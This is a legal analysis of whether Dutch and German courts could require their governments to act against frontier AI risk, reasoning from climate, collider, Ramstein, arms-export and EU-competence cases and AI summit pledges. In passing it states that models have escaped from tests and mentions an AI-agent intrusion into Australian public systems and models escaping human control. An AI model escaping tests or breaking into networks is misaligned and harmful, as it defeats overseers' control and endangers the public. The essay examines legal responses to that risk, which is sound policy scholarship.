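On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought by an association of older Swiss women who said that heatwaves endangered them. The court found, for the first time, that a state had violated the Convention by doing too little to limit climate change. Switzerland had set no quantified national emissions budget and had missed its own target for 2020. According to *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025), the judges based the duty under Article 8 on science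 and international climate commitments but, unlike the Dutch judges, did not prescribe a reduction target.

The court also rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. Switzerland could be held responsible if reasonable measures that its authorities had failed to take could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or mitigating the harm. The claimants did not have to prove that those measures would have kept them safe.

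The British judge, Tim Eicke, dissented. He thought the majority had created obligations without a basis in the Convention and that elected bodies should set climate policy. A government would repeat his argument if a plaintiff tried to extend the judgment to AI.

In *Cannavacciuolo* (2025), a case about the dumping of toxic waste near Naples, the court refused to let environmental associations bring complaints on the terms it had granted the Swiss women. Wewerinke-Singh explains that the court had justified those terms by the special features of climate change, including the need to share burdens between generations. An association concerned about AI could argue that AI has the same features, but the court might not agree.

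### When the share is close to zero

Much of the reasoning in Urgenda depends on the fact that emissions from different countries add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Rotterdam warms the planet as much as a tonne from Texas, so the Netherlands could reduce the total by reducing its own share. But if a few companies abroad create the danger from frontier AI, a country that trains no such models has no share to reduce, and a court cannot order an equivalent of the 25 per cent emissions cut in Urgenda.

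The climate courts also relied on treaties to decide what each country owed. In a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire, the Dutch state argued that it already did more than many countries and could not be held solely responsible for a global problem. The Hague District Court (2026) answered that the parties to the UN climate convention had deliberately designed a system in which each country is responsible for a part. No treaty divides responsibility for AI risk among states.

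The argument about accountability is also weaker for AI than for climate change. If every country could excuse itself by citing its small share of emissions, nobody would be accountable for most of the warming. But two countries host nearly all frontier AI development, so it is possible to say who should act even if the Netherlands and Germany are excused.

The test from *KlimaSeniorinnen* applies better because it depends on what a state's measures could achieve, not on how much the state contributed to the danger. A country with no emissions would still have to protect its people from heatwaves. By the same logic, a country with no frontier developers may have to protect its hospitals from attacks that use foreign models.

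The size of the share also depends on what a court counts. The Netherlands trains no frontier models, but ASML is the only company in the world that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and lasers for these machines. If a court counted this equipment instead of the models, it could hardly call the Dutch contribution small. The climate judgments do not settle whether a state is responsible for what a developer does when a company in that state supplies a tool to a chip maker whose customers sell chips to the developer.

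### The complaint about CERN's collider

German courts have already dealt with a case about a potentially catastrophic project abroad. In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich went to the administrative court in Cologne over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the research organisation CERN built near Geneva. She feared that its collisions could produce miniature black holes that would grow and, in the worst case, destroy the Earth in less than five years.

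She wanted the German government to use the means available under international law to limit the collider's experiments to energies that older accelerators had already reached. She did not ask it to shut the collider down. Germany had some influence because it was one of CERN's 20 member states and had a vote on the council that set the organisation's programme.

The administrative courts refused, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint on 18 February 2010. Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) nevertheless sets out a test for feared catastrophes. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If the feared result of a scientific project is a disaster of apocalyptic scale, that result must be practically impossible according to current science and technology.

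If there is a comprehensible way for such a disaster to happen, and scientists either discuss it or cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the risky activity, it must stop. But everyone has to live with the remaining risk from purely hypothetical chains of events, because nobody can exclude them with absolute certainty.

The woman lost before the court could apply those sentences in her favour, although they sound very helpful to an AI complainant. A complainant must first give a coherent account of the danger, and she had not done so. Most physicists ruled out even the assumptions behind her scenario, and the few who disagreed said only that nobody had refuted their models. Some of her additional theories had never been published or worked out. The judges added that a complainant who fears a larger disaster must still give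 a coherent account of it, because otherwise anyone could stop a research project by inventing a suitable warning.

They contrasted her case with earlier ones about nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and the dispute was whether engineers could contain it.

AI falls somewhere between the collider and the nuclear reactor. Prominent researchers and the developers' executives have warned about it, and models have already escaped from tests. The physicists could also point out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without visible harm, and AI researchers have no such reassuring argument. But a claim that a future model will kill everyone still includes steps that nobody has observed, and a government could call it the kind of untestable story that the judges rejected. A complainant would do better to begin with a narrower danger,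 such as a model that disables hospital networks, and present expert evidence for each step.

The German government has less influence over AI companies than it had over CERN, because it has no vote on the board of OpenAI or DeepSeek. The court expressly left open whether the protective duty applies when the danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs, so the decision does not establish a duty even where the government has more influence.

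Its most useful part is the duty to investigate. Where reasonable doubts about safety remain, the authorities must make every effort to recognise possible dangers early and must obtain an expert risk assessment. If they have done so responsibly, the courts do not replace the government's judgment with their own. In the CERN case, the government had considered the science and concluded there was no danger. A complainant in an AI case could ask whether Germany has made a comparable assessment of frontier models. The government would presumably point to its new AI safety institute, and the dispute would then be about the quality of the institute's work.

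The decision has limited authority because a chamber of three judges issued it and found the complaint inadmissible. A full senate could depart from it, but a lower court would probably take its test seriously.

### What Ramstein adds

In the Ramstein case, the potential victims were abroad and part of the equipment was in Germany. The Yemeni complainants had lost relatives to an American drone strike in August 2012 and wanted Germany to stop the United States from using Ramstein air base for drone operations in Yemen. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), a report on an earlier stage of the case, explains how the operations worked. Pilots in the United States sent signals through a fibre-optic cable to Ramstein, where a satellite relay station passed them on to drones that usually took off from Djibouti. The pilots needed such a relay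 because the Earth's curvature prevented them from controlling the drones directly.

The complainants partly succeeded in 2019, when the higher administrative court in Münster ordered Germany to take suitable steps to ensure that the use of the base complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2020.

On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against the complainants. It accepted that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights, even those of foreigners abroad, but held that individuals cannot sue on this mandate alone. The mandate becomes an enforceable duty if two conditions are met. There must be a sufficient connection with German public authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight, and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the international rules that protect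 life.

The relay station met the first condition. The second was not met because the judges found the American interpretation of international law tenable. They gave considerable weight to the German government's view of that question, which belongs to foreign and security policy. According to The Star's *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025), the government had warned that Germany could not remain a reliable member of alliances if it had to police foreign forces abroad merely because they had a base there.

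An AI case would be easier for people living in Germany in one respect, because they should not have to prove systematic violations of international law. That requirement is part of the special rule for foreigners abroad, and the ordinary protective duty already covers threats to life in Germany, including threats from other countries. This helps them because no treaty forbids companies from training dangerous models.

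The remedy would be the harder part. The Yemenis could point to a particular installation on German territory, Ramstein, but a German resident who fears a model trained in Texas may have nothing similar. If the developer trained the model in a data centre near Frankfurt, the connection to Germany would be as strong as it was at Ramstein.

The judges would again defer to the government in any case that required Germany to confront Washington. Their deference rested partly on the trust that normally exists between allies. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* notes that it remains open whether the same standard applies to countries outside the alliance, so judges might defer less if the complaint were about China. It also suggests that the general mandate could extend to social media, because users face an overwhelmingly powerful company and usually cannot protect themselves. That argument applies at least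 as well to frontier AI.

### Export licences and the F-35 case

Export licences give the Netherlands more influence over frontier AI than anything else it controls. The government has not let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China, and since September 2023 it has also required licences for some of the company's less advanced machines. An EU regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses lets Member States impose extra controls to protect public security or human rights.

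Refusing a licence for China makes it harder for Chinese developers to obtain advanced chips. It does little to slow American developers, who mostly depend on chips made in Taiwan. The Netherlands could in principle also restrict deliveries of chipmaking machines to Taiwan, but this would affect the makers of phones, cars and medical equipment too. The restrictions would take time to work, because the machines already in Taiwan would keep running as long as someone maintained them. A Dutch court is unlikely to order this.

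A court could more plausibly tell the government to reconsider a licence, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in a case about parts for F-35 fighter jets. Oxfam Novib and other organisations wanted the Netherlands to stop sending these parts to Israel during the war in Gaza. In February 2024, the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the state to end the exports because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the jets to commit serious violations of international humanitarian law (Prakken d'Oliveira, *Supreme Court orders Minister to properly assess export of F-35 parts*, 2025).

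On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) partly agreed with the state. It held that assessing the risk was the minister's task, not the appeal judges', but that he had to apply the correct legal criterion and had not yet done so. The court gave him six weeks to reassess the licence and said the claimants could bring the result back to the civil court. Exports to Israel remained prohibited in the meantime.

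The state had also argued that a Dutch ban would be pointless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway (WorldECR, 2025), but this did not prevent the order. The same argument would be much weaker for EUV machines, since no other company could replace ASML.

Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the Supreme Court for focusing too much on the wording of the international rules and too little on their purpose. The cabinet welcomed the ruling. It said in its first response, published by the lower house of parliament (the Tweede Kamer), that the ruling confirmed its view that decisions on foreign policy and national security belong to the government, under parliament's supervision.

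The cabinet then reassessed the licence and kept Israel excluded from it. According to its letter in Tweede Kamer (2025), a ceasefire had begun, but one month was too short to judge whether it would last. The cabinet promised to reassess again within six months. It also stressed that the order did not concern parts sent from the Netherlands to other countries. The Dutch government told parliament that it had applied the regular criteria of the EU's common rules on arms exports.

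The organisations thus kept the export ban they wanted, although the Supreme Court had refused to let judges impose it. It is hard to know how much the order contributed, because the cabinet had said before the reassessment that it was unlikely to resume exports under the circumstances.

A plaintiff suing over AI risk could ask for a similar order about ASML's licences, but would have less legal support. The minister must refuse an arms export licence if there is a clear risk of serious violations, but no rule requires him to refuse ASML a licence because chips made with its machines might help someone train a dangerous model. The plaintiff could argue only that the minister had ignored a relevant danger to public security.

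According to the abstract of *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, the Supreme Court found no international duty to reassess an existing arms licence when circumstances change, though a minister who voluntarily reassesses one must apply the international criteria. A plaintiff might therefore also have to wait until ASML applied for a new licence or the government reviewed an old one.

In Germany, claimants seem unable to obtain even a reassessment. A Palestinian man whose wife and daughter had died in an Israeli air strike challenged two licences for exports to Israel, mainly of housings for tank transmissions. The administrative courts held that German export law gives people in his position no right to challenge a licence. On 3 February 2026, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2026) found that the constitution did not generally require such a right and dismissed his complaint as inadmissible.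 ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026) also reports the court's view that the state's protective obligations do not generally entitle an individual to a specific action.

ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, had supported the complainant. Two of its lawyers argue in Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) that the judges mistook the existence of a legal framework for protection. Without standing, they say, nobody can show in court that the government disregards its own rules. They represented the losing side, but the problem they describe is real. A German resident who challenged an export of Zeiss mirrors because of AI risk would probably also be denied standing before any judge considered the danger.

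### Data centres and public contracts

In both countries, people who live near a planned data centre can challenge its permit, and courts often review such permits. Dutch planning rules already exclude very large data centres from most of the country. In a permit case, judges would normally examine noise, land use, water and damage to nature. They would not ask whether the computers will train a language model, because planning law has a different purpose.

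Refusing permits would barely slow frontier development, because the developer could build in Norway or Texas. People in the Netherlands and Germany could still use the model or suffer from its misuse. Permits matter more if a developer wants to train or test a model in either country. As far as EU law allows, the state could then regulate an activity within its borders, as the Dutch state could in Urgenda.

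A ministry can require independent tests when it buys an AI model. But this mainly protects the citizens whose files the model would process, and the developer can continue its research without the contract. Governments could have more influence if many of them set the same condition, but a judge in The Hague cannot order other governments to do so.

Residents would also find it hard to challenge a purchase in court, because procurement law mainly protects companies that want the contract. A losing bidder can complain that the ministry treated it unfairly, but a resident who thinks the ministry bought an unsafe system would need another legal basis, such as the duty of care or the right to private life. This might work if a hospital or benefits office had installed a model despite known faults, but not for a general demand that the state buy only the safest AI.

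### Power grids, hospitals and government networks

The state has far more control over the systems an AI model could attack. It runs government networks itself and regulates companies that supply electricity, water and health care. The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive requires many of them to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. The directive sets only minimum requirements, so the Dutch and German governments can demand more.

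Better protection would have a real prospect of mitigating harm, which is the test in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, even though it would not slow frontier developers. It would also help against human hackers, so the government could not easily argue that the measure depends on a speculative view of AI.

Germany has a useful precedent in a 2021 case about software flaws. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the state's general mandate can become a concrete duty to protect users against attacks by others once the authorities learn of a security gap, although it dismissed the complaint itself as inadmissible. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* points out that people depend heavily on information technology and usually know much less about such gaps than the state does.

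Suppose a foreign developer warns Germany's cybersecurity agency that the developer's model has found a flaw in the software of 200 hospitals, and the agency neither tells the hospitals nor takes any other precaution. The danger began with a foreign model, but the state knows which hospitals are at risk and can act to protect them. A court could find a breach of duty without deciding whether advanced AI threatens humanity. It could not reasonably order the state to make every network secure, because nobody knows how to do that.

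The Australian intrusion would be useful evidence in such a case because it suggests that governments should expect AI agents to get into public systems. The plaintiff would still have to show that a Dutch or German system had a comparable weakness.

### Preparing for what the state cannot prevent

In December 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had violated its constitutional duty to protect people with disabilities during the coronavirus pandemic, a danger that came from outside the country. People with disabilities feared that doctors would give them lower priority if intensive care units ran out of beds, and the legislature had done nothing to prevent such discrimination. The judges did not ask who had caused the pandemic or whether Germany could end it.

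That case rested on the constitution's special protection of disabled people, so it does not establish a general right to emergency plans. But a complaint that Germany had no plan for an AI-assisted attack on several hospitals at once would resemble that case more than a complaint that Germany had failed to stop OpenAI would.

The Bundestag passed rules on allocating intensive care beds in 2022, but the court struck them down in 2025 because the federation lacked the power to make them. The German states are also mainly responsible for disaster relief, so a complainant would have to work out which government should have made the plan.

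The Bonaire judgment helps with that point. About 26,000 people live on Bonaire, a Dutch island off the coast of Venezuela. Greenpeace Netherlands sued the state on their behalf, and The Hague District Court ruled on 28 January 2026 that the state had violated their rights under Article 8 of the Convention. The judges considered measures to limit climate change (mitigation) and measures to prepare for its effects (adaptation) together. The government had known since at least the early 1990s that Bonaire would suffer earlier than the European Netherlands, and that the local authorities lacked the staff, money and expertise to cope. It still acted later and less systematically on Bonaire than in the European Netherlands.

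The state could not use the division of tasks between The Hague and the island as an excuse. A country is free to choose its own constitutional structure, but it cannot use the difficulties this creates as a defence against people whose human rights it has violated. A German judge would not have to follow a Dutch district court, but the argument applies equally to a federation like Germany.

The court ordered the state to take timely and effective measures, including drawing up and carrying out an adaptation plan. It did not specify the plan's contents, because that choice belongs to the government and parliament. The same approach would work well in an AI case, because a Dutch court could order the state to plan for a long failure of hospital or payment systems without deciding how many backup generators or how much cash the country needs.

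The islanders had two advantages that AI plaintiffs lack. The state had accepted obligations under the UN climate treaties, and the court judged the state's conduct against them. The parties also agreed that Bonaire was already suffering from climate change and would suffer more. Greenpeace had commissioned research from a university institute in Amsterdam, and the Dutch weather service had published its own scenarios for the island. An AI plaintiff would need similar research on a particular danger in the Netherlands, such as the likely effects of a large cyberattack on Dutch hospitals.

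EU law gives plaintiffs a modest starting point, because it requires Member States to assess their disaster risks regularly and report the main results to the Commission. A plaintiff could cite the Dutch assessment against the state if it treated AI-assisted attacks as serious and no plan followed, or ask the state to explain the omission if it left such attacks out.

The overall assessment in the Bonaire case could also count against a state that has no frontier developers. A government that says it cannot prevent the danger has less excuse for failing to prepare. Preparation can keep hospitals open during a cyberattack, but it offers little protection against a model that has escaped human control altogether, if that can happen. To reduce that danger, a state without frontier developers would have to influence the countries that have them.

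## Can a court make a government negotiate, and what are its summit pledges worth?

A state without frontier developers can use diplomacy to try to influence the countries that have them. A plaintiff could ask a court to order the government to do this, or could rely on the government's pledges at AI summits. These pledges are weaker than the climate pledges that helped Urgenda, because they contain no figure that a court could enforce. Judges also leave most diplomacy to the government, and EU law restricts what the Netherlands or Germany may propose alone. A court could more plausibly make the government explain what it has done, or perhaps make it raise the matter in Brussels.

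### From a scientific range to a court order

The climate pledges in Urgenda were not legally binding either, but the judgment of the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) shows how they still led to an enforceable figure.

Governments referred to the climate panel's range of 25 to 40 per cent in the Bali Action Plan of 2007. In Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol urged developed countries to raise their targets to match the range. A year later in Durban they aimed for a cut of "at least" 25 to 40 per cent. They repeated this in Doha, and the conferences in Warsaw, Lima and Paris endorsed it again.

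The judges justified using the non-binding conference decisions by citing how the European Court of Human Rights interprets the convention. In *Demir and Baykara* (2008), a Turkish case about trade unions for municipal workers, that court held that international texts can count even if the state has not ratified them, as long as they show common ground among modern societies. The Dutch judges concluded that non-binding agreements can help define a positive obligation if they express a very widely supported view. They therefore treated the conference decisions as evidence of what the right to life, which binds the state, required.

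The state objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The judges answered that each country was responsible for its own part, that Dutch emissions per person were very high, and that the state had given no reason why it should do less than the average.

The state's own record weakened its case. In a letter to parliament on 12 October 2009, the Dutch environment minister wrote that the cuts offered by developed countries fell short of the 25 to 40 per cent needed for a credible path to limiting warming to two degrees. In court the state defended its later, lower target by arguing that it could catch up after 2020, but it never showed how. When the appeal judges asked what cut its long-term targets implied for 2020, the state answered 28 per cent.

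The Supreme Court of the Netherlands therefore held the state to the bottom of the range. It added that courts must be cautious about deriving a duty from non-binding agreements and may do so only in clear-cut cases.

*Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* (2025) finds similar reasoning in other countries. In the Belgian case *Klimaatzaak*, for example, the appeal judges used international commitments to help set a minimum for emissions cuts. The German judges in *Neubauer* did not need to do this, because the Federal Climate Change Act had already adopted the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. A German plaintiff in an AI case would have no such statute to rely on.

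### What governments promised at the AI summits

Germany, the Netherlands and the EU supported all four of the following texts.

| Text | United States and China | Main promise on severe risks | Number or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both joined | Study the risks together and adopt policies based on them | A further meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Only the United States joined | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks | Proposals for the next summit, in France |
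| Paris statement, 2025 | Only China joined | No new promise | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Both joined | Voluntary cooperation | None |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that escape human control. They promised to develop safety policies but added that these might differ with national circumstances, so a government could keep the promise with almost any policy.

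The Seoul summit came closest to setting a standard. Ministers there agreed to develop thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons or to evade human oversight. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society on proposals to discuss in France, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks*. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

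The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. The participants praised the safety work of the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but mainly discussed access to AI, jobs and energy use. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's joint statement.

A year later in New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a declaration that Fortune (2026) describes as non-binding and containing few commitments. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft from nine days before the planned signing. The draft describes nearly every initiative as "voluntary" and mentions the security of AI systems, but not catastrophic harm or thresholds.

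The climate pledges became firmer over the years, as the change from Cancún to Durban shows, but the AI pledges became weaker after Seoul. A government could reasonably argue that countries now agree less about how to respond to severe AI risk than they did in 2024.

No scientific body has proposed a limit for AI that governments could endorse, either. The International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries have written since the Bletchley summit, reviews the evidence but does not recommend particular policies. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on AI, but the panel's reports are also not supposed to prescribe policy.

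Suppose such a panel concluded that no company should run a model with certain hacking abilities unless the company had isolated it from the internet. If governments repeated that standard at several summits, and the Dutch government applied it for years before dropping it without explanation, a plaintiff could make an argument close to the one in Urgenda. A Dutch court would still have to decide whether the AI Act left the state free to impose the standard.

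### What a plaintiff can do with the present pledges

The Bletchley Declaration is useful evidence that the state knows of the danger. It also helps rebut the argument that nobody serious believes in the danger, which defeated the complaint about CERN's collider. But the governments acknowledged only a "potential" for catastrophe. They did not concede a real and immediate risk or say how likely the harm was.

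In the Seoul statement, the Netherlands and Germany promised to work on thresholds ahead of a summit that has since taken place, so a plaintiff can ask the more specific question of what they contributed. The promise was collective, and a state could have worked hard on proposals that others rejected. A court could hardly order either state to adopt a particular threshold on this basis, but it could ask for an account of what happened.

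Some companies promised more than the governments did. In Seoul, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged to publish their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These pledges are also voluntary, but a plaintiff suing one of the companies could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does.

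International law sometimes binds a state to a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had committed itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had said so publicly and intended to be bound. The AI summit texts show no such intention. Even a binding promise would be owed to other states, so a resident would still need a rule of national or human rights law to enforce it.

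### Foreign policy in German and Dutch courts

Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, was serving a life sentence in Berlin's Spandau prison, which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union jointly ran. He wanted the German courts to make West Germany do more to get him released, for example by taking the matter to the United Nations. In its decision of 16 December 1980, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state must protect its citizens against foreign powers but rejected his complaint.

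The judges gave the government wide discretion because the outcome of foreign policy depends largely on what other countries want. The government had already appealed for Hess's release several times, and it could decide for itself what further steps to take. The same reasoning applies to an AI case, since the US and Chinese governments would decide whether a treaty on frontier AI succeeds.

Dutch judges are similarly cautious. In 2004 an association of lawyers for peace and other claimants wanted to stop the Netherlands from supporting American military action in Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held that civil courts must show great restraint in foreign affairs and defence, because policy in these fields depends heavily on political choices.

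A later case came closer to an order to negotiate. On 11 November 2019 the District Court in The Hague ordered the state to make every effort to bring home 56 children of Dutch women who had joined Islamic State. The children were in camps in northern Syria, so the state would have had to deal with the Kurdish authorities there. The Court of Appeal overturned the order eleven days later, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in June 2020. Both courts left the decision to the state even though it concerned identifiable children in immediate danger.

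Neubauer is more encouraging for plaintiffs. The Federal Constitutional Court held there that Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to seek an international solution to climate change, because no country can solve the problem alone. This is consistent with Hess, since the state may still choose how to pursue one.

Article 20a would not cover most dangers from AI, but a complainant could try to derive the same obligation from the protective duty in Article 2(2). The argument is reasonable, because diplomacy may be one of the few suitable means against a danger from abroad. But the complainant would have to show that the government had done nothing, or that its efforts were completely inadequate. That would be difficult, because Germany has joined every summit declaration and says it favours a G7 solution.

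In October 2016, German judges let the government approve an EU decision to provisionally apply CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, on several conditions. One was that the government had to ensure Germany could end provisional application on its own. These conditions protected the constitution against a treaty that already existed. An order to seek a new treaty would interfere much more with the government's choices.

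### Why a Member State may not negotiate alone

A government might not be free to propose an AI treaty, because the EU sometimes has the sole power to conclude an international agreement (exclusive external competence). Member States may then act only with the EU's permission.

The rule comes from the Court of Justice's 1971 *ERTA* judgment, on an agreement about the working hours of lorry crews. The Court held that once the EU has adopted common rules, Member States may no longer make agreements with other countries that affect those rules. Article 3(2) TFEU now gives the EU exclusive competence if an agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". An agreement does not have to match the EU rules exactly. In 2014 the Court found that only the EU could negotiate a Council of Europe convention on the rights of broadcasters, because EU rules already covered most of the subject.

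The restriction applies well before anyone signs a treaty. Greece once proposed that the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopt checklists for the security of ships and ports. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that Greece had broken EU law, because the proposal could have led to international rules affecting an EU regulation. Greece pointed out that the Commission had refused to discuss the idea beforehand, but the Court answered that this did not entitle Greece to act alone.

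Even where the EU and its Member States share the power to act, each state has a treaty duty of sincere cooperation, which requires it to assist the EU and not endanger its objectives. *Commission v Sweden* (2010) concerned a convention on long-lasting pollutants to which both Sweden and the EU were parties. In 2005, while the Member States were discussing in the Council of the EU which substances to propose adding to the convention, Sweden on its own proposed PFOS, one of the PFAS chemicals.

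The Court of Justice held that Sweden had broken EU law by departing from a common strategy when it proposed restricting PFOS under the convention. The EU had taken no formal decision against such a proposal, but the discussions showed that it wanted to wait, partly because of the cost. Sweden's proposal could also have led to a rule binding on the EU. The proposal succeeded in 2009, when the parties to the convention agreed to restrict PFOS.

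Whether these rules would block a Dutch proposal on AI depends on its content. A treaty on safety tests before a model's release would overlap heavily with Chapter V of the AI Act, so only the EU could negotiate it. The position is less clear for a treaty on training, because the Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. A plaintiff can argue that the Netherlands may still regulate training at home and may therefore negotiate a treaty on it. However, a limit on training would determine which models companies could later sell in the EU, and the Court of Justice might find that this would affect the common rules.

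The Netherlands could more easily propose a treaty on purely military AI, because the Act does not cover military AI and national security remains a national responsibility. These reasons would not apply to a treaty that limited the training of commercial models, even if it were called arms control.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One AI treaty already exists, but neither Germany nor the Netherlands has signed it in its own right. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The treaty requires governments to respect general principles of human rights, democracy and the rule of law in their dealings with AI systems.

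The EU's decision to sign the convention shows how the rules on external competence work. *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2218* (2024) is based on Article 114 TFEU, like most of the AI Act. The Council of the European Union reasoned that the convention overlaps so much with the Act and other EU law that it may affect common rules. The EU therefore has exclusive competence, and "only the Union should become a party". The Commission signed on the EU's behalf in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

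The ministers allowed for one exception. They wanted the EU to have 27 votes, one for each Member State, in the body that oversees the convention. If the EU could not get them despite its best efforts, the Commission was to propose allowing the Member States to join as well. The Netherlands could then become a party, but only with the EU's permission.

The decision does not settle who may conclude other AI treaties. The Council of the European Union says the division of powers must be assessed separately for each future agreement. The Council also described the AI Act as generally based on full harmonisation, but it was referring to AI *systems*, as recital 1 of the Act does. A plaintiff could argue that this description does not cover a treaty on training *models*.

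*Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit* (Woll, 2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Switzerland among the other signatories, but not China. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of the EU still had to decide on conclusion, the step by which the EU binds itself to the convention.

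Once the convention is in force for the EU, it will also bind the Member States under Article 216(2) TFEU. Article 16 of the convention would matter most to a Dutch plaintiff. It requires each party to have measures for identifying and reducing risks, and to consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

This is less helpful than it sounds. A party only has to assess whether a moratorium is needed, and it decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights. The convention generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and it does not cover activities that protect national security. Woll notes that the convention has no binding sanctions. The Council of the EU also intends to implement it within the EU exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, so a Dutch court could not easily derive a separate national duty from it.

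### An order to propose a treaty

Suppose a Dutch court ordered the government to propose a treaty at the UN General Assembly that would ban training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the AI Act's threshold.

Dutch constitutional law would be the first obstacle. Article 90 of the Constitution requires the government to promote the international legal order, but it is much too general to require this particular treaty. If a court may not order parliament to pass a statute with specific content, it is hard to see why it could order a minister to propose a treaty with specific content. The Urgenda order avoided this problem because it required a result that the Netherlands could achieve itself, whereas no Dutch measure can guarantee that other countries accept a treaty.

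The choice of 10^27 would also need a justification. Without a scientific or diplomatic consensus on the number, the judges would be setting it themselves, and the Hague Court of Appeal refused to set a number that way for Shell's scope 3 emissions.

The order might also force the Netherlands to break EU law. If the treaty fell under the EU's exclusive competence, a Dutch proposal would be unlawful for the same reason as the Greek one. If it did not, the government would still have to respect any common strategy in the Council of the EU, as Sweden should have done. A judgment from The Hague would not excuse a breach, because a Member State is responsible for what its courts do. A judge considering such an order would therefore probably have to refer a question to the Court of Justice first.

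### Raising the matter in the Council of the EU

An order to raise the matter in the Council of the EU would avoid most of these problems. Under EU law, Member States should discuss their ideas there before they approach other countries. A Dutch minister could ask to put frontier AI on the agenda and try to persuade colleagues that the EU should seek a treaty. A simple majority (14 of the 27 Member States) can ask the Commission for a proposal under Article 241 TFEU, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, it recommends negotiations, and the Council can authorise them.

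The Member States already discuss AI diplomacy in the Council. The revised draft of the New Delhi Declaration reached a Council working party on telecommunications on 10 February 2026, about a week before the summit. The Dutch and German governments could have asked then for a renewed commitment to thresholds, and can do so before the next summit.

A Dutch court would still hesitate to tell a minister what to discuss with other governments, because the Supreme Court usually considers that a political choice. The court would have to limit itself to the aim, such as seeking EU action on models that can escape human control, and leave the wording, timing and possible compromises to the minister. It could not tell the minister how to vote, since nobody can know in advance what the options will be.

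A claim would have a better chance if the government had told the court that only the EU could act, because it could then hardly object if a judge asked it to take the matter to the EU. Germany's Basic Law already requires the federal government to take the Bundestag's opinion into account when it takes part in EU legislation. German ministers are therefore used to receiving some instructions on EU legislation, though from parliament rather than from judges.

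### Reporting on efforts and giving reasons

A court could interfere even less by ordering the government to publish, within six months, what it has done to reduce the danger through diplomacy. The report might cover its work on the Seoul thresholds, its contributions in Brussels and its talks with the countries where frontier developers are based. The government would not have to take any further action. It could also leave confidential negotiations out of the report, as long as it did not use secrecy to avoid reporting at all.

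Such a report would do little by itself to protect residents, but it would provide evidence. If it showed that the Netherlands had never sent anyone to work on the thresholds it promised to develop, members of parliament could ask why, and a plaintiff could cite the omission in a later lawsuit.

An order to give reasons for inaction goes slightly further, because the government must defend its choice. A European Court of Human Rights judgment on air pollution from a Georgian power plant, which the Supreme Court of the Netherlands quoted in Urgenda, supports such an order. The Strasbourg court said it was not its task to decide exactly what the state should have done. But the state had to justify with detailed and rigorous data why certain people should bear a heavy burden for everyone else, and Georgia had produced no such data.

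The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in a foreign policy case. In *H.F. and Others v France* (2022), French grandparents wanted France to bring home their daughters and grandchildren from camps in Syria. The judges found no general right to be brought home, but held that France had violated the convention because no independent body had reviewed the refusals for arbitrariness. They required France to reconsider the requests promptly. The case depended on a citizen's right to enter their own country, which AI plaintiffs cannot rely on, but it shows that judges can demand reasons for a diplomatic decision without making the decision themselves.

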